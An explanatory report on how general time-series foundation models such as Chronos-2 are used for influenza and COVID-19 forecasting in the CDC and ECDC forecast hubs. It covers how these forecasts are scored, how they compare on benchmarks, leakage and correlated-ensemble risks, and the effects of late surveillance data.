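# Misuse and fairness risks of general forecasting models in epidemic and public-health prediction

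## What does it mean to forecast an epidemic with a general model?

Epidemic forecasting uses current data to estimate how much illness a disease will cause in the coming weeks, including how many people will see a doctor with flu-like symptoms, enter hospital, or die. Health agencies in the United States and Europe run forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams in one format, score them against what later happens, and combine them into a single forecast called an ensemble. For most of the hubs' history, the forecasts came from models built for an epidemic disease, or at least fitted to its past counts.

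Developers train a general forecasting model (machine-learning researchers often say "time-series foundation model") once, on time series from many fields, such as electricity use, road traffic and retail sales. Anyone can then apply it to a series outside the training data. Given a few years of weekly hospital admissions for influenza, it returns a forecast almost at once, and the user needs no knowledge of the disease. Such models now contribute forecasts to at least one official hub. Much of the evidence on who gets bad forecasts and what effects those forecasts have concerns earlier models built for epidemics, so it applies only partly to general models.

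### Nowcasts, forecasts and scenario projections

On a chart these can look much the same: a line of past counts, then a shaded fan. They answer different questions.

A nowcast estimates the present. Hospitals report late, so the first published count for a week is usually incomplete, and a nowcast uses past reporting delays to estimate the final count. A forecast estimates the near future, typically one to four weeks ahead. A scenario projection estimates what would happen over months or years under stated assumptions. MADMC's *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026), which a disease-modelling centre at the University of Minnesota wrote for public health staff, matches each to the decisions it serves. Nowcasts support day-to-day operations. Forecasts support planning, public messaging and operational choices within a season. Scenario projections support policy and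 preparation for future seasons. The guide gives the example of estimating how many hospitalisations and deaths would follow, in a mild season and in a severe one, if vaccine uptake among older adults fell by 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

The conditions a scenario projection assumes matter more than how far ahead it looks. Anyone can check a two-week forecast two weeks later, but a scenario projection can be checked against what happened only if its conditions come true. A good record at forecasting is therefore weak evidence of skill at scenario projection.

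The line between nowcast and forecast is less clear. FluSight, the influenza hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects both in one file. Under the 2025–26 rules in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams submit predictions by Wednesday night for the week ending that Saturday and the three weeks after it. The newest official admissions data on that Wednesday cover the previous week, so a FluSight "nowcast" is a prediction for a week still in progress.

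### How a general model turns a series into a forecast

Chronos-2, a model from Amazon Web Services, is a good worked example because its developers have documented it closely and it forecasts for the European hub. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

Scaling comes first, since the same model has to accept megawatts, dollars and hospital admissions. Chronos-2 takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the series' own history and converts each value y to

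$$\tilde{y} = \sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine behaves like a logarithm for large values. Suppose a state averages 100 admissions a week with a standard deviation of 50. A week with 250 admissions is three standard deviations above the mean and becomes 1.82, while a week with 1,100 is twenty above and becomes 3.69. Ansari and colleagues chose this function partly to limit the influence of outliers on training. That is sensible for most series, but in an epidemic the outlier may be the outbreak, so it is important to check how such a model behaves near a peak. Scaling also means that a series running between 10 and 50 admissions can look identical to one running between 1,000 and 5,000, because the model receives the shape of the curve without the number of people.

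Next the software cuts the scaled series into patches, short runs of consecutive values that serve as input units, like words in a language model. Each patch comes with a time index and a mask that is 1 where a value exists and 0 where it is missing. The mask distinguishes a missing week from a week with zero cases. But because it has only two values, a week for which half the hospitals have reported is treated as fully observed unless the person preparing the data marks it as missing.

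Patches of one fixed length do not suit every field equally well. *Large Pre-trained time series models for cross-domain Time series analysis tasks* (Kamarthi and Prakash, 2023) points out that an epidemic series is smooth out of season and complicated during an outbreak. Its general model, LPTM, therefore learns where to divide a series into patches for each field, while Chronos-2 keeps the patch length fixed.

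Pretraining is the step that needs the most computation, and it happens once. The developers repeatedly hide part of a series, have the model fill it in, measure the error and adjust the model's parameters (120 million in Chronos-2) to reduce it. For LPTM, Kamarthi and Prakash used American records of eleven diseases going back to 1888, including smallpox, polio and influenza, together with electricity data, traffic speeds in California, and bicycle and taxi demand in New York. Chronos-2's single-series training data mix real and artificial datasets. Its examples of several series moving together are all artificial. A program generates random trends and cycles and then links them, sometimes with a delay. A later, longer paper, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), gives infections that lead to a rise in hospitalisations as an example of such a delayed link. The model learns a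 range of shapes and lags from these data, but it contains no representation of pathogens or the people who catch them.

Those linked examples matter because Chronos-2 can forecast several series jointly. Some of its layers combine information across time within one series, and others combine it across a group of series, such as the flu rates of many countries. Combining information across countries helps those with short records most, and it also makes each country's forecast depend on what the others report.

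The model outputs 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each future week, and the software then reverses the scaling to convert them back into admissions or cases. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. This is called a zero-shot forecast because nobody has trained or tuned the model on the series it is forecasting.

A forecast is zero-shot if the model was not trained on the series it predicts, even if it was trained on other data from the same field. A model pretrained on a century of American influenza data can therefore make a zero-shot forecast of this winter's influenza, though it would be odd to call that model ignorant of the disease. Training data can also overlap with the benchmarks used for testing. Ansari and colleagues excluded the test portions of one large benchmark from their training data but included some of its training portions. For strictly zero-shot results, they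 refer readers to a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series.

### The alternatives

A mechanistic model represents transmission explicitly. The simplest kind divides N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. In each unit of time it moves βSI/N people from susceptible to infected and γI from infected to recovered, where β is the rate of infectious contact and γ the rate of recovery. Infections grow while βS/N is larger than γ and shrink once enough people have left the susceptible group. The peak therefore follows from the equations, and a modeller can lower β to estimate the effect of fewer contacts. Predictive Science, a company that submits to FluSight, runs a version that adds hospitalisation and lets the basic reproduction number, the number of people one case would infect in a fully susceptible population, vary over time. Other teams add age groups, contact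 surveys or travel data. Each addition gives the model information that a general model lacks, but also introduces an assumption that may be wrong.

Statistical models fitted to one disease look for regularities in its past counts and don't model transmission. The classic example is ARIMA, which predicts the next change in a series from a weighted sum of recent changes and recent errors, with weights fitted to that series. *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles* (2026) applies this family of models to flu admissions in 48 US states. Neither ARIMA nor Chronos-2 has any biology built in, but ARIMA learns regularities from the disease's own record, while Chronos-2 brings them from other fields. A disease's own record can be short. The admissions data that FluSight supplies begin with the 2020–21 season, so they cover only six completed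 winters. That is little data for training a model from scratch, which is the best argument for using one trained on other fields.

Some researchers would pretrain models on epidemics instead. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model entirely on outbreaks simulated with mechanistic models. Like a general model, Mantis needs no retraining for a new disease, but it has learned only from outbreaks that follow the rules of contagion its makers wrote into the simulators. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (2026), a perspective article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, argues for epidemic-specific pretraining and names the obstacles, including fragmented surveillance data and epidemic dynamics that change over time. Both general and epidemic-specific models are called "foundation models", so the term alone does not show whether a model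 was trained on epidemics, on other data such as shop sales, or on both.

It is not settled which kind of model forecasts best. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten seasons by CDC staff, found that no type of model consistently outperformed the others. The review classified models as statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning or hybrid, with no separate category for general models. *EpiCastBench* (2026) tests general models on many epidemic datasets and finds that they perform strongly overall, but less reliably on small datasets with many zeros.

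### Quantiles, pinball loss, WIS and coverage

A quantile forecast gives values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. If the 0.9 quantile for next week's admissions is 100, the forecaster puts the chance of staying below 100 at 90 per cent. Two quantiles make an interval, so the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles enclose the central 80 per cent of the forecast distribution. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked its teams for 23 quantiles, which are listed in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020). Chronos-2 produces 21 quantiles, which do not include 0.025 and 0.975, the ends of the 95 per cent interval, so a team using it in the Hub's format would have to interpolate them.

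The standard penalty for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For quantile level q, forecast f and outcome y,

$$L_q(f,y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-q)\,(f-y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With q = 0.9 and f = 100, the loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 if 150 people are admitted and 0.1 × 50 = 5 if 50 are admitted. Both misses are 50 people, but the first loss is nine times the second, so a forecaster minimises the average loss by placing f where the outcome exceeds it about one time in ten. Neither branch of the loss is ever negative. If a formula or a piece of code has f − y in the first branch, the outcome of 150 scores −45, which rewards the forecaster for guessing too low. Chronos-2's training minimises this loss (with the correct sign), summed over its 21 quantiles and measured on the scaled values.

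Hubs need one score for the whole set of quantiles, and most use the weighted interval score, or WIS, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard of the field. Bracher and colleagues build it from intervals. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

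where **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A forecaster pays for width, and pays more for an outcome outside the interval, in proportion to the distance. With K intervals and a median m,

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) equals the average of the doubled pinball losses over all the quantiles. Suppose the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles are 60, 100 and 150, and the outcome is 170. The pinball losses are 11, 35 and 18, which give 42.7 when doubled and averaged. Using the interval score instead, the 80 per cent interval scores 90 + 10 × 20 = 290, and (½ × 70 + 0.1 × 290) / 1.5 is also 42.7. Lower scores are better, and an outcome of 110 would have given a WIS of 9.3.

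The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the same units as the data, in this case hospital admissions, so large states dominate a plain average across states. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing a model's score by that of a simple baseline. FluSight's baseline uses last week's count as its median forecast.

WIS is also proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting something other than what they believe. Proper scores can still disagree about which forecast is better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital demand when the outcome is 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a 95 per cent quantile of 118; the second has a mean of 80 and a 95 per cent quantile of 128. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to exactly 190, slightly favours the first because it is more spread out. WIS favours the second, 87.8 against 103.9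 (lower is better), because it came closer. The second seems more useful for someone estimating how many beds are needed. Bracher and colleagues add that the right score depends on the consequences of different errors, and so on who uses the forecast.

Coverage is how often the outcome falls inside the stated interval. An 80 per cent interval should contain it about 80 per cent of the time, and a forecaster whose 80 per cent intervals contain it half the time is overconfident. *EpiFlow* computes coverage for each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the true value. Very wide intervals can achieve high coverage without being informative, so coverage should be reported with the weighted interval score (WIS), which also penalises width. Average coverage can also hide differences between regions. If 95 per cent intervals contain the outcome 99 per cent of the time in one half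 of the country and 91 per cent in the other, overall coverage is still 95 per cent.

### General models in FluSight and RespiCast

CDC has run FluSight since 2013. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, reports that 46 forecasts from 36 groups were eligible for the ensemble in at least one jurisdiction. The ensemble forecast 8,300 to 34,400 national admissions for the week ending 28 November, roughly two weeks ahead. The top of that range is about four times the bottom.

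The page lists teams and model names but not methods, so it does not establish that any general model contributes to the US ensemble. One entry is ACCIDDA-Chromantis, from the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics. The name could combine Chronos and Mantis, but that would not show how the model works. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* states that teams must describe their methods in a metadata file. Without such a description, the entry should not count as a general model.

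The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) opened RespiCast in November 2023 to succeed its COVID-19 hub. According to ECDC's *Background* page, the hub forecasts weekly indicators one to four weeks ahead. ECDC's *Community* page lists Chronos-2 among the contributors, run zero-shot with joint forecasting across locations switched on. It covers the hub's syndromic indicators, flu-like illness and acute respiratory infection. Abdul Fatir Ansari, the first author of both Chronos-2 papers, submits it in a personal capacity and not for Amazon. Its inputs are two surveillance datasets, while several mechanistic models on the same list also use population figures and surveys of who meets whom. One of these models has a separate compartment for susceptible people who have become cautious.

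A team at Queen Mary University of London also uses TabPFN-TS to submit COVID-19 forecasts. It is a borderline case under the definition because it adapts a model pretrained for tabular data, though Ansari and colleagues group it with the pretrained forecasting models.

ECDC uses results from the RespiCast hub directly and passes them to public health professionals for situational awareness and planning. Interest in general models is understandable because, in a zero-shot test on RespiCast data from 31 countries, Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-2 was competitive with the hub's ensemble at one week and better at longer horizons.

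Most users see only the ensemble, not the individual forecasts. Both hubs take a median across models, in RespiCast's case quantile by quantile, so one extreme forecast among dozens hardly changes the result. How much this improves accuracy is open to dispute. Hines and colleagues place FluSight's ensemble among the top forecasts every year, while Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) note that CDC's COVID-19 ensemble beat the best single model by only 1 per cent and that its flu ensembles have often ranked below individual models. Both findings can be true. Nobody knows in advance which model will be best, and an agency that uses an ensemble doesn't have to guess. But a median protects against one model's mistake only if the other models do not share it. If many teams submitted the same pretrained model under different names, the ensemble would count that model's forecast several times.

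### How harm can arise

The most obvious source of harm is error in ordinary use. An agency uses a forecast as intended to plan next week's beds or staff, but the forecast is wrong or its interval is too narrow. CDC warns that the FluSight ensemble may miss rapid changes, which is when hospitals most need the forecast. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy had dropped during rapid changes that season. The warning is about the ensemble as a whole and does not single out general models.

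Unequal error is a separate problem, because a forecast can be accurate on average but inaccurate for particular people. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (2024) checks whether errors in county forecasts differ by race, ethnicity and degree of urbanisation. The audited models were COVID-19 forecasting models, not general ones. If officials use the forecasts to allocate beds or tests, the places with the worst forecasts get the worst allocation, and a national accuracy score may not show this. One precise definition of fairness here is error parity, which requires that errors not differ between population groups.

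An accurate forecast can also cause harm when someone uses it for a purpose it cannot support. ECDC cautions that RespiCast forecasts reflect reported data and not necessarily the underlying disease, and advises against comparing countries by absolute numbers. Ranking countries by forecast cases would ignore both points. Separate quantiles for each week do not show whether a bad first week tends to be followed by a bad second one, so a planner cannot simply add them up to forecast demand for a whole month.

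The most tempting misuse is to treat a forecast as a prediction of what would happen if someone acted differently. General models make this easy because some of them accept future values of other series as inputs. Ansari and colleagues give Chronos-2 invented promotion schedules for a shop, find that predicted sales rise and fall with them, and conclude that the model can serve as a simulator for planning. The example is only an illustration, because there is no record of what sales would have been under the invented schedules. *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation* applies general models to assessing public health policy. Hypotheticals are harder to forecast for epidemics because governments tighten restrictions when cases are rising. Strict rules and growing case counts therefore appear together in the historical data, and a model that has learned only to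 predict may forecast more cases if a country tightens its restrictions.

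## How accurate are general models on epidemics?

Zero-shot forecasts from general models look good compared with those from simple statistical models, especially several weeks ahead, but worse compared with those from neural networks trained on a long record of the same disease. Almost all of this evidence is retrospective. Conclusions about how good general models are also differ between studies, partly because the studies use competitors of very different strength.

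### Early tests

In *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti and colleagues tested five pretrained models (TabPFN-TS, TimeGPT, TimesFM, Lag-Llama and Chronos) on flu-like illness, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), chickenpox, dengue, COVID-19 and bronchiolitis in newborns. They report good accuracy four weeks ahead and reliable estimates, months in advance, of when an epidemic would peak. They write only that the pretrained models "possibly" did better than statistical and mechanistic ones where data were scarce. The result on peak timing is less surprising for a disease like RSV, which tends to return at about the same time each year, because last year's peak week is already a decent forecast.

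Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test on hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection, using weekly counts from South Korea, Singapore and Chongqing. For forecasts one week ahead, ARIMA did about as well as a general model called Moirai. At five weeks ahead, TimesFM did best on every dataset when given 100 weeks of history. At ten weeks ahead, a smaller version of TimesFM did well with 50 weeks of history but worse with more. This is odd because more history should help, and it means users have to test the input length too.

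*Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics* covers eleven datasets and three diseases and reports the strongest results for TimeGPT and TiRex. The best model varies between studies, so an agency cannot assume that the top model in a published ranking will be the best on its own data.

### Seventeen models on regional influenza

Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 models on the share of outpatient visits for flu-like illness in the ten regions that the US health department uses. The record covers about twenty years and ends in early 2025. The researchers held back the later weeks for testing and forecast one to four weeks ahead. They scored point forecasts only, by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses. Some of their results:

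| Model | Trained on the flu data? | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Yes | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| Time-LLM | Yes, after pretraining on text | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| Chronos-T5-base | No | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| PatchTST | Yes | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST with M4 | Yes, after pretraining on M4 | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.415 |
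| MultiFoundationCore | Yes, after pretraining | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

Time-LLM passes a numerical series through GPT-2, a language model. Chronos-T5, a predecessor of Chronos-2, converts values into a fixed vocabulary of tokens, as a language model does with words. LSTM and PatchTST are neural networks that work on the numbers directly. MultiFoundationCore, Jafari and colleagues' own model, combines several pretrained forecasters. M4 is a collection of about 100,000 time series from many fields.

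At one week ahead, Chronos, used zero-shot, is about as accurate as ARIMA, the classic statistical method. At four weeks, it is clearly better than ARIMA but clearly worse than PatchTST, a neural network trained on twenty years of flu data. ARIMA's squared error is 59 per cent higher than that of Chronos, and Chronos's is 73 per cent higher than PatchTST's, or about 31 per cent higher after taking the square root.

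Jafari and colleagues attribute the weak results of Chronos and Time-LLM to their language-model designs, which may lose numerical detail that matters in an epidemic. Their table only partly supports this. They also tested Chronos-Bolt, which takes in patches of numbers and predicts quantiles directly, and its best version averaged 0.730, slightly worse than the token-based Chronos. A simpler explanation for Chronos's results is that its competitors had trained on flu data and it had not. *Forecasting Univariate Root-Mean-Square Vibration Sequences*, a benchmark on machine vibration, warns that comparing a zero-shot model with models trained on the target series is not a controlled test of their designs. Training on flu data can matter a lot, since tuning Time-LLM on it reduced the model's one-week error from 10.4 to 0.337. Testing Chronos after tuning it on flu data would have helped to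 separate the two explanations.

On this task, pretraining on data from other fields helped modestly. It cut PatchTST's average error from 0.439 to 0.415 with M4 and to 0.422 with California traffic data. Refitting the ordinary PatchTST every 10 weeks instead of every 200 helped about as much as pretraining on the traffic data, also cutting the error to 0.422.

The researchers also trained models on some regions and tested them on others. PatchTST had the lowest error one week ahead, at 0.166, which was 31 per cent higher than the 0.127 it reached when trained on earlier data from the same regions. The change of regions may explain little of that increase, because the second set of test data was probably just harder. The error of Chronos-T5-base rose by 44 per cent, from 0.151 to 0.218, although Jafari and colleagues had not trained it on any region in either test. Ten large regions of one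 country are also an easy case for transfer. The four-week version of this test included only PatchTST and two other trained networks, and no zero-shot model.

FluSight forecasts are of hospital admissions, which have a much shorter record. In a comparison using about three seasons of regional admissions, the best model that used admissions alone was a deliberately tiny LSTM, with a mean squared error of 0.0026 on normalised data, compared with 0.0036 for PatchTST and 0.0060 for Time-LLM. Unfortunately, the comparison did not include Chronos, and a zero-shot model should have its best chance when the record is short.

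### Forty datasets with default settings

General models do much better in *EpiCastBench*, which compares 15 models on 40 datasets. Twenty-one of the datasets cover COVID-19, nine cover dengue, and the rest cover influenza, Zika, chikungunya, tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox. The short-term task is to forecast 7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months ahead, depending on how often the data are reported. The main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's average absolute error by the average absolute change between consecutive observations in the training data.

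On the short-term task, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.04 out of 15 and TimesFM had 2.43. The next best was KAN, a type of neural network, at 5.66, followed by two methods based on decision trees at 6.04 and 6.28. On the long-term task (30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months), TimesFM came first with an average rank of 2.21. The difference between the two general models was not statistically significant, while most other models were significantly worse than the best one.

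Six trained models, however, beat Chronos-2 on chickenpox in Hungary, and XGBoost, one of the tree-based methods, beat it easily on monthly dengue in Brazil (0.95 against 1.61). The benchmark paper concludes that classical models do better on irregular diseases such as dengue, but general models won on several dengue datasets.

The rankings are based on a comparison with weak competitors. Each model used a window of 24 observations, mostly default settings, 50 training passes through the data and a single random seed. For weekly data, 24 observations cover less than half a year, so the window excludes the same point in the previous winter. The authors acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. The 15 models include no ARIMA, mechanistic model or hub ensemble, and the only classical statistical method is a naive baseline.

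The paper's random-walk baseline looks wrong. A random walk should repeat the last value, but for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 cases in Czechia, the baseline's root mean squared error was 217 cases, against 0.93 for Chronos-2. Repeating the last count could hardly miss by that much in a week when another model was off by about one case. The baseline was probably forecasting something closer to the long-run average, so beating it is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

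Many of the tests also seem to fall in quiet periods. Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.025 on COVID-19 in Belgium, so its average error was one-fortieth of a typical daily change in the training data. One would expect an error that small if case counts had become low and stable by October 2023, when the Belgian series ends. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how general models forecast a wave. It does show that they are stable in quiet periods, which is useful because several trained networks produced absurd forecasts on the same kind of data.

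### Opposite results on nearly the same data

One of the influenza datasets in *EpiCastBench* has ten weekly American series running from 1997 to September 2020, probably from the same ten regions that Jafari and colleagues used. On this dataset, Chronos-2 had a short-term error (MASE) of 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best of the trained models and 7.5 for the LSTM. In Jafari and colleagues' tests, however, the LSTM beat every version of Chronos by a wide margin.

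The two studies used different versions of Chronos and tested different weeks. Chronos-2 may well be better at this task. The error formula in *EpiCastBench* covers a single period after the training data, which here would be four weeks in late summer, outside the flu season. But the most likely main cause is the LSTM's training. Its error was twice that of a poor baseline, so it learned almost nothing useful from more than twenty years of data, and Jafari and colleagues showed that the same type of network can do far better on such a series.

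Nobody would choose to deploy the LSTM from *EpiCastBench*, so a general model that beats it offers little evidence that an agency should replace a good model. The comparison is more relevant to an agency without modelling staff, whose realistic alternative to a general model may be an untuned network or no forecast at all.

The choice of forecast horizon can also mislead readers. Jafari and colleagues point out that a popular machine-learning benchmark for flu-like illness tests forecasts 24 to 60 weeks ahead on a single national series. Time-LLM's reported results on that benchmark were excellent, but its advantage disappeared at the one- to four-week horizons that health agencies ask for.

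### Mantis and the missing comparison

Dudley and colleagues tested Mantis, the model pretrained only on simulated outbreaks, against forecasts of state COVID-19 deaths that teams submitted to the US hub early in the pandemic. They divided each model's error by that of a baseline that repeats the last value. Mantis had a relative mean absolute error of 0.65, and the CDC ensemble had 0.66. The ensemble was slightly better on the weighted interval score (WIS), with 0.61 to Mantis's 0.63. Mantis's 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome 91 per cent of the time, and the ensemble's did so 90 per cent of the time.

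Mantis is best described as matching the ensemble. This is still impressive, because the hub teams refitted their models every week and could correct strange forecasts by hand, while Dudley and colleagues did not adjust the Mantis forecasts. However, Mantis received hospitalisation data as an extra input and was less accurate without it.

Mantis is built specifically for epidemics, so its success isn't evidence that general models are accurate. Dudley and colleagues also tried two general models, Chronos and TimePFN, but left both out of the results table, reporting that neither was competitive. Without the scores, readers can't tell how much less accurate Chronos was, or on which diseases. The scores matter because their claim conflicts with the results in *EpiCastBench*, although those results are for the newer Chronos-2.

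When Dudley and colleagues trained the same network on real COVID-19 data alone, its error was 262 per cent higher than that of the version trained on simulations. This is strong evidence that some kind of pretraining helps in a new outbreak. It doesn't show whether pretraining on simulated epidemics, as Mantis does, works better than pretraining on data about electricity and retail sales, as Chronos does. The missing scores would also have answered that question.

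Other researchers are trying to combine the approaches. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* gives a pretrained forecaster hidden compartments based on the groups in a mechanistic model. It also notes that an earlier model by Kamarthi and colleagues, pretrained on various diseases, has no complete public implementation, so outsiders cannot easily check that model either.

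### How a test can flatter a model

A general model's pretraining data may include the test series. The model can then reproduce an old outbreak partly from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. This risk is especially high for epidemics because there are few long public records and researchers keep reusing them. All 40 datasets in *EpiCastBench* are public, and TimesFM was pretrained on a large body of real-world series. *EpiCastBench* does not list overlap with pretraining data among its limitations. This does not prove that there is any, but a user should want to see it ruled out.

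Removing the exact test series from the training data may not prevent leakage. Neighbouring countries often have the same wave at nearly the same time, so a model trained on Dutch cases from one winter already has indirect information about Belgian cases from that winter. Related measurements from one place cause a similar problem. Jafari and colleagues found that PatchTST gained most from pretraining on flu hospitalisations. That series covers about the last three seasons, and the test weeks for flu-like illness come from the end of a record that stops in early 2025, so the two overlap unless the researchers cut off the hospital data before the test period. They may have done this, since they describe their data handling as leakage-free.

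Developers can also build hindsight into a model. Mantis has never trained on a real COVID-19 series, but its developers designed the simulations after the pandemic, and their reference list includes 2022 and 2023 estimates of COVID-19's latent period and of waning vaccine protection. Teams forecasting in the spring of 2020 did not have these estimates. The safest test is to forecast weeks that came after the model's release.

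Revised data give a model a less obvious advantage. A fair test gives the model the counts as they stood on the forecast date and scores its forecast against the final counts. Jafari and colleagues used the versions available at the time, and Dudley and colleagues did so as far as they could. *EpiCastBench* uses finished historical datasets, so its models may have received more accurate recent values than a forecaster would have had.

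A model can have a low average error and still forecast badly at turning points, the weeks when an epidemic takes off or peaks. Suppose model A misses by 10 admissions in each of 48 quiet weeks and by 300 in each of the four weeks around the peak. Model B misses by 25 in the quiet weeks and by 150 around the peak. A has the lower average error, 32 admissions against 35, but its errors are twice as large when hospitals are fullest. B has the lower mean squared error, about 2,300 against 7,000. Two evaluators could therefore correctly rank the same forecasts differently. But the choice of measure cannot explain all of the disagreement between the studies, because general models also did well in *EpiCastBench* on root mean squared error.

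There is good evidence that the hubs' existing models fail in this way. CDC's evaluation of forecasts for the 2023–24 flu season found that coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. Pretraining a model on epidemics does not remove the problem. In an eight-week test on dengue in the Brazilian state of Alagoas, Mantis, which was pretrained this way, predicted the height of the 2004 surge well but placed it 18 weeks too early. A health department that acted on that forecast would have spent money on spraying and extra staff months before the surge.

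There is little direct evidence on how well general models predict turning points, because the main results from Jafari and colleagues and from *EpiCastBench* do not separate them from other weeks. Evaluators should report accuracy at turning points separately, but alongside the full-season score, because a model that predicts a surge every week would look excellent if they scored only the weeks with a surge.

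### No live scores yet

A live hub deals with both leakage and revised data, since nobody can train on next week's admissions. For the 2025–26 season, however, no model identified as general has public hub scores.

The closest available source is Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a page where a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University charts the accuracy of FluSight models. In February 2026, no model on that page or its COVID-19 counterpart had a name referring to Chronos, TimesFM or TabPFN, though a general model could be there under another name. Neither page included ACCIDDA-Chromantis. In Europe, ECDC's list of RespiCast contributors gives no scores for Chronos-2. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers only the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, and the ten-season FluSight review by Hines and colleagues also ends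 with 2024–25.

Ansari and colleagues' favourable result for Chronos-2 on RespiCast data comes from a retrospective test by the model's own developers. It is encouraging, but many models built for epidemic forecasting have performed poorly in live use. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the hub's simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The ensemble ranked second and then fifth. In Delphi's *season summary 2025*, the best flu model had a mean WIS of 128.6, about 9 per cent lower than the ensemble's 140.8. Most teams' 95 per cent intervals were too narrow. A general model could be useful without ranking first, but it should at least beat the baseline, and its 95 per cent intervals should contain the outcome about 95 per cent of the time.

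### When many teams use one model

If general models prove accurate, many teams may adopt the same one, which could make an ensemble of their forecasts worse. An ensemble works because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so the error of their average has variance

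$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[nv + n(n-1)rv\right] = v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With n = 46, as on CDC's November 2026 list, the average of the forecasts has an error variance of 0.02v if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0). If r = 0.5, the variance is 0.51v, about the same as from averaging two independent forecasts. Adding more teams would then hardly reduce it, because it cannot fall below rv, which is 0.5v here.

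In real hubs, r is already above 0 because every team relies on much the same surveillance data and some teams submit two models. A shared general model would raise it further. If 10 of the 46 forecasts were identical and all other errors were unrelated, the variance would be 0.06v, three times as high as with 46 independent forecasts. With 23 identical forecasts, it would be 0.26v.

Taking the median, as FluSight and RespiCast do, would not solve this. If 24 of 46 forecasts were identical, the median would equal that forecast whatever the other 22 teams submitted, but the published ensemble would still appear to combine 46 independent forecasts.

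Using different general models may help less than it seems. In *EpiCastBench*, Chronos-2 and TimesFM often had almost the same error, such as 0.858 and 0.856 on COVID-19 in Brazil and 3.70 and 3.72 on COVID-19 in Colombia. Errors of the same size can differ in direction, so this does not prove that the models fail together. The best model in Jafari and colleagues' tests combined several pretrained forecasters, which suggests that their errors differ somewhat. Hubs keep the past forecasts needed to measure r directly and could do so before giving each of several general models full weight.

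## What happens when surveillance data are late, revised or interrupted?

Even an accurate model will give a bad forecast if the latest counts are wrong, and the first count published for a week is usually incomplete. Epidemiologists call the later revision of these counts backfill, and a data vintage is the version of a dataset that existed on a given date. Late reports affect every forecasting model, but they are a particular problem for zero-shot forecasts from general models, because users often give the model only the series of counts.

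### How a growing epidemic can look like a shrinking one

Suppose that true weekly admissions are 100, 120, 144 and 173, so the epidemic is growing by 20 per cent a week. Hospitals have reported all admissions for the first two weeks, but only 90 per cent for the third and 60 per cent for the fourth. The model therefore receives 100, 120, 130 and 104. It may well forecast a further decline, although the true figure for the next week will be about 207 if growth continues at the same rate.

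If x is the true number of admissions in a week, p the share reported so far and y the count that the model receives, then y = px and

$$\frac{y_t}{y_{t-1}} = \frac{x_t}{x_{t-1}} \times \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}$$

In the fourth week the left side is 0.8, which is 1.2 × 0.67. It would also be 0.8 if reporting were complete and admissions had fallen by a fifth. No model, however large, can distinguish the two explanations from the series alone. At best, its forecast reflects whichever pattern was more common in its training data, which presumably consist mostly of finished records, where the last value is as complete as the first.

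The formula also shows that steady undercounting distorts a forecast less than a change in reporting does. If hospitals always report 75 per cent of admissions, p cancels out and the growth rate is correct, but the level is a quarter too low, and the undercount may be larger for some groups of patients.

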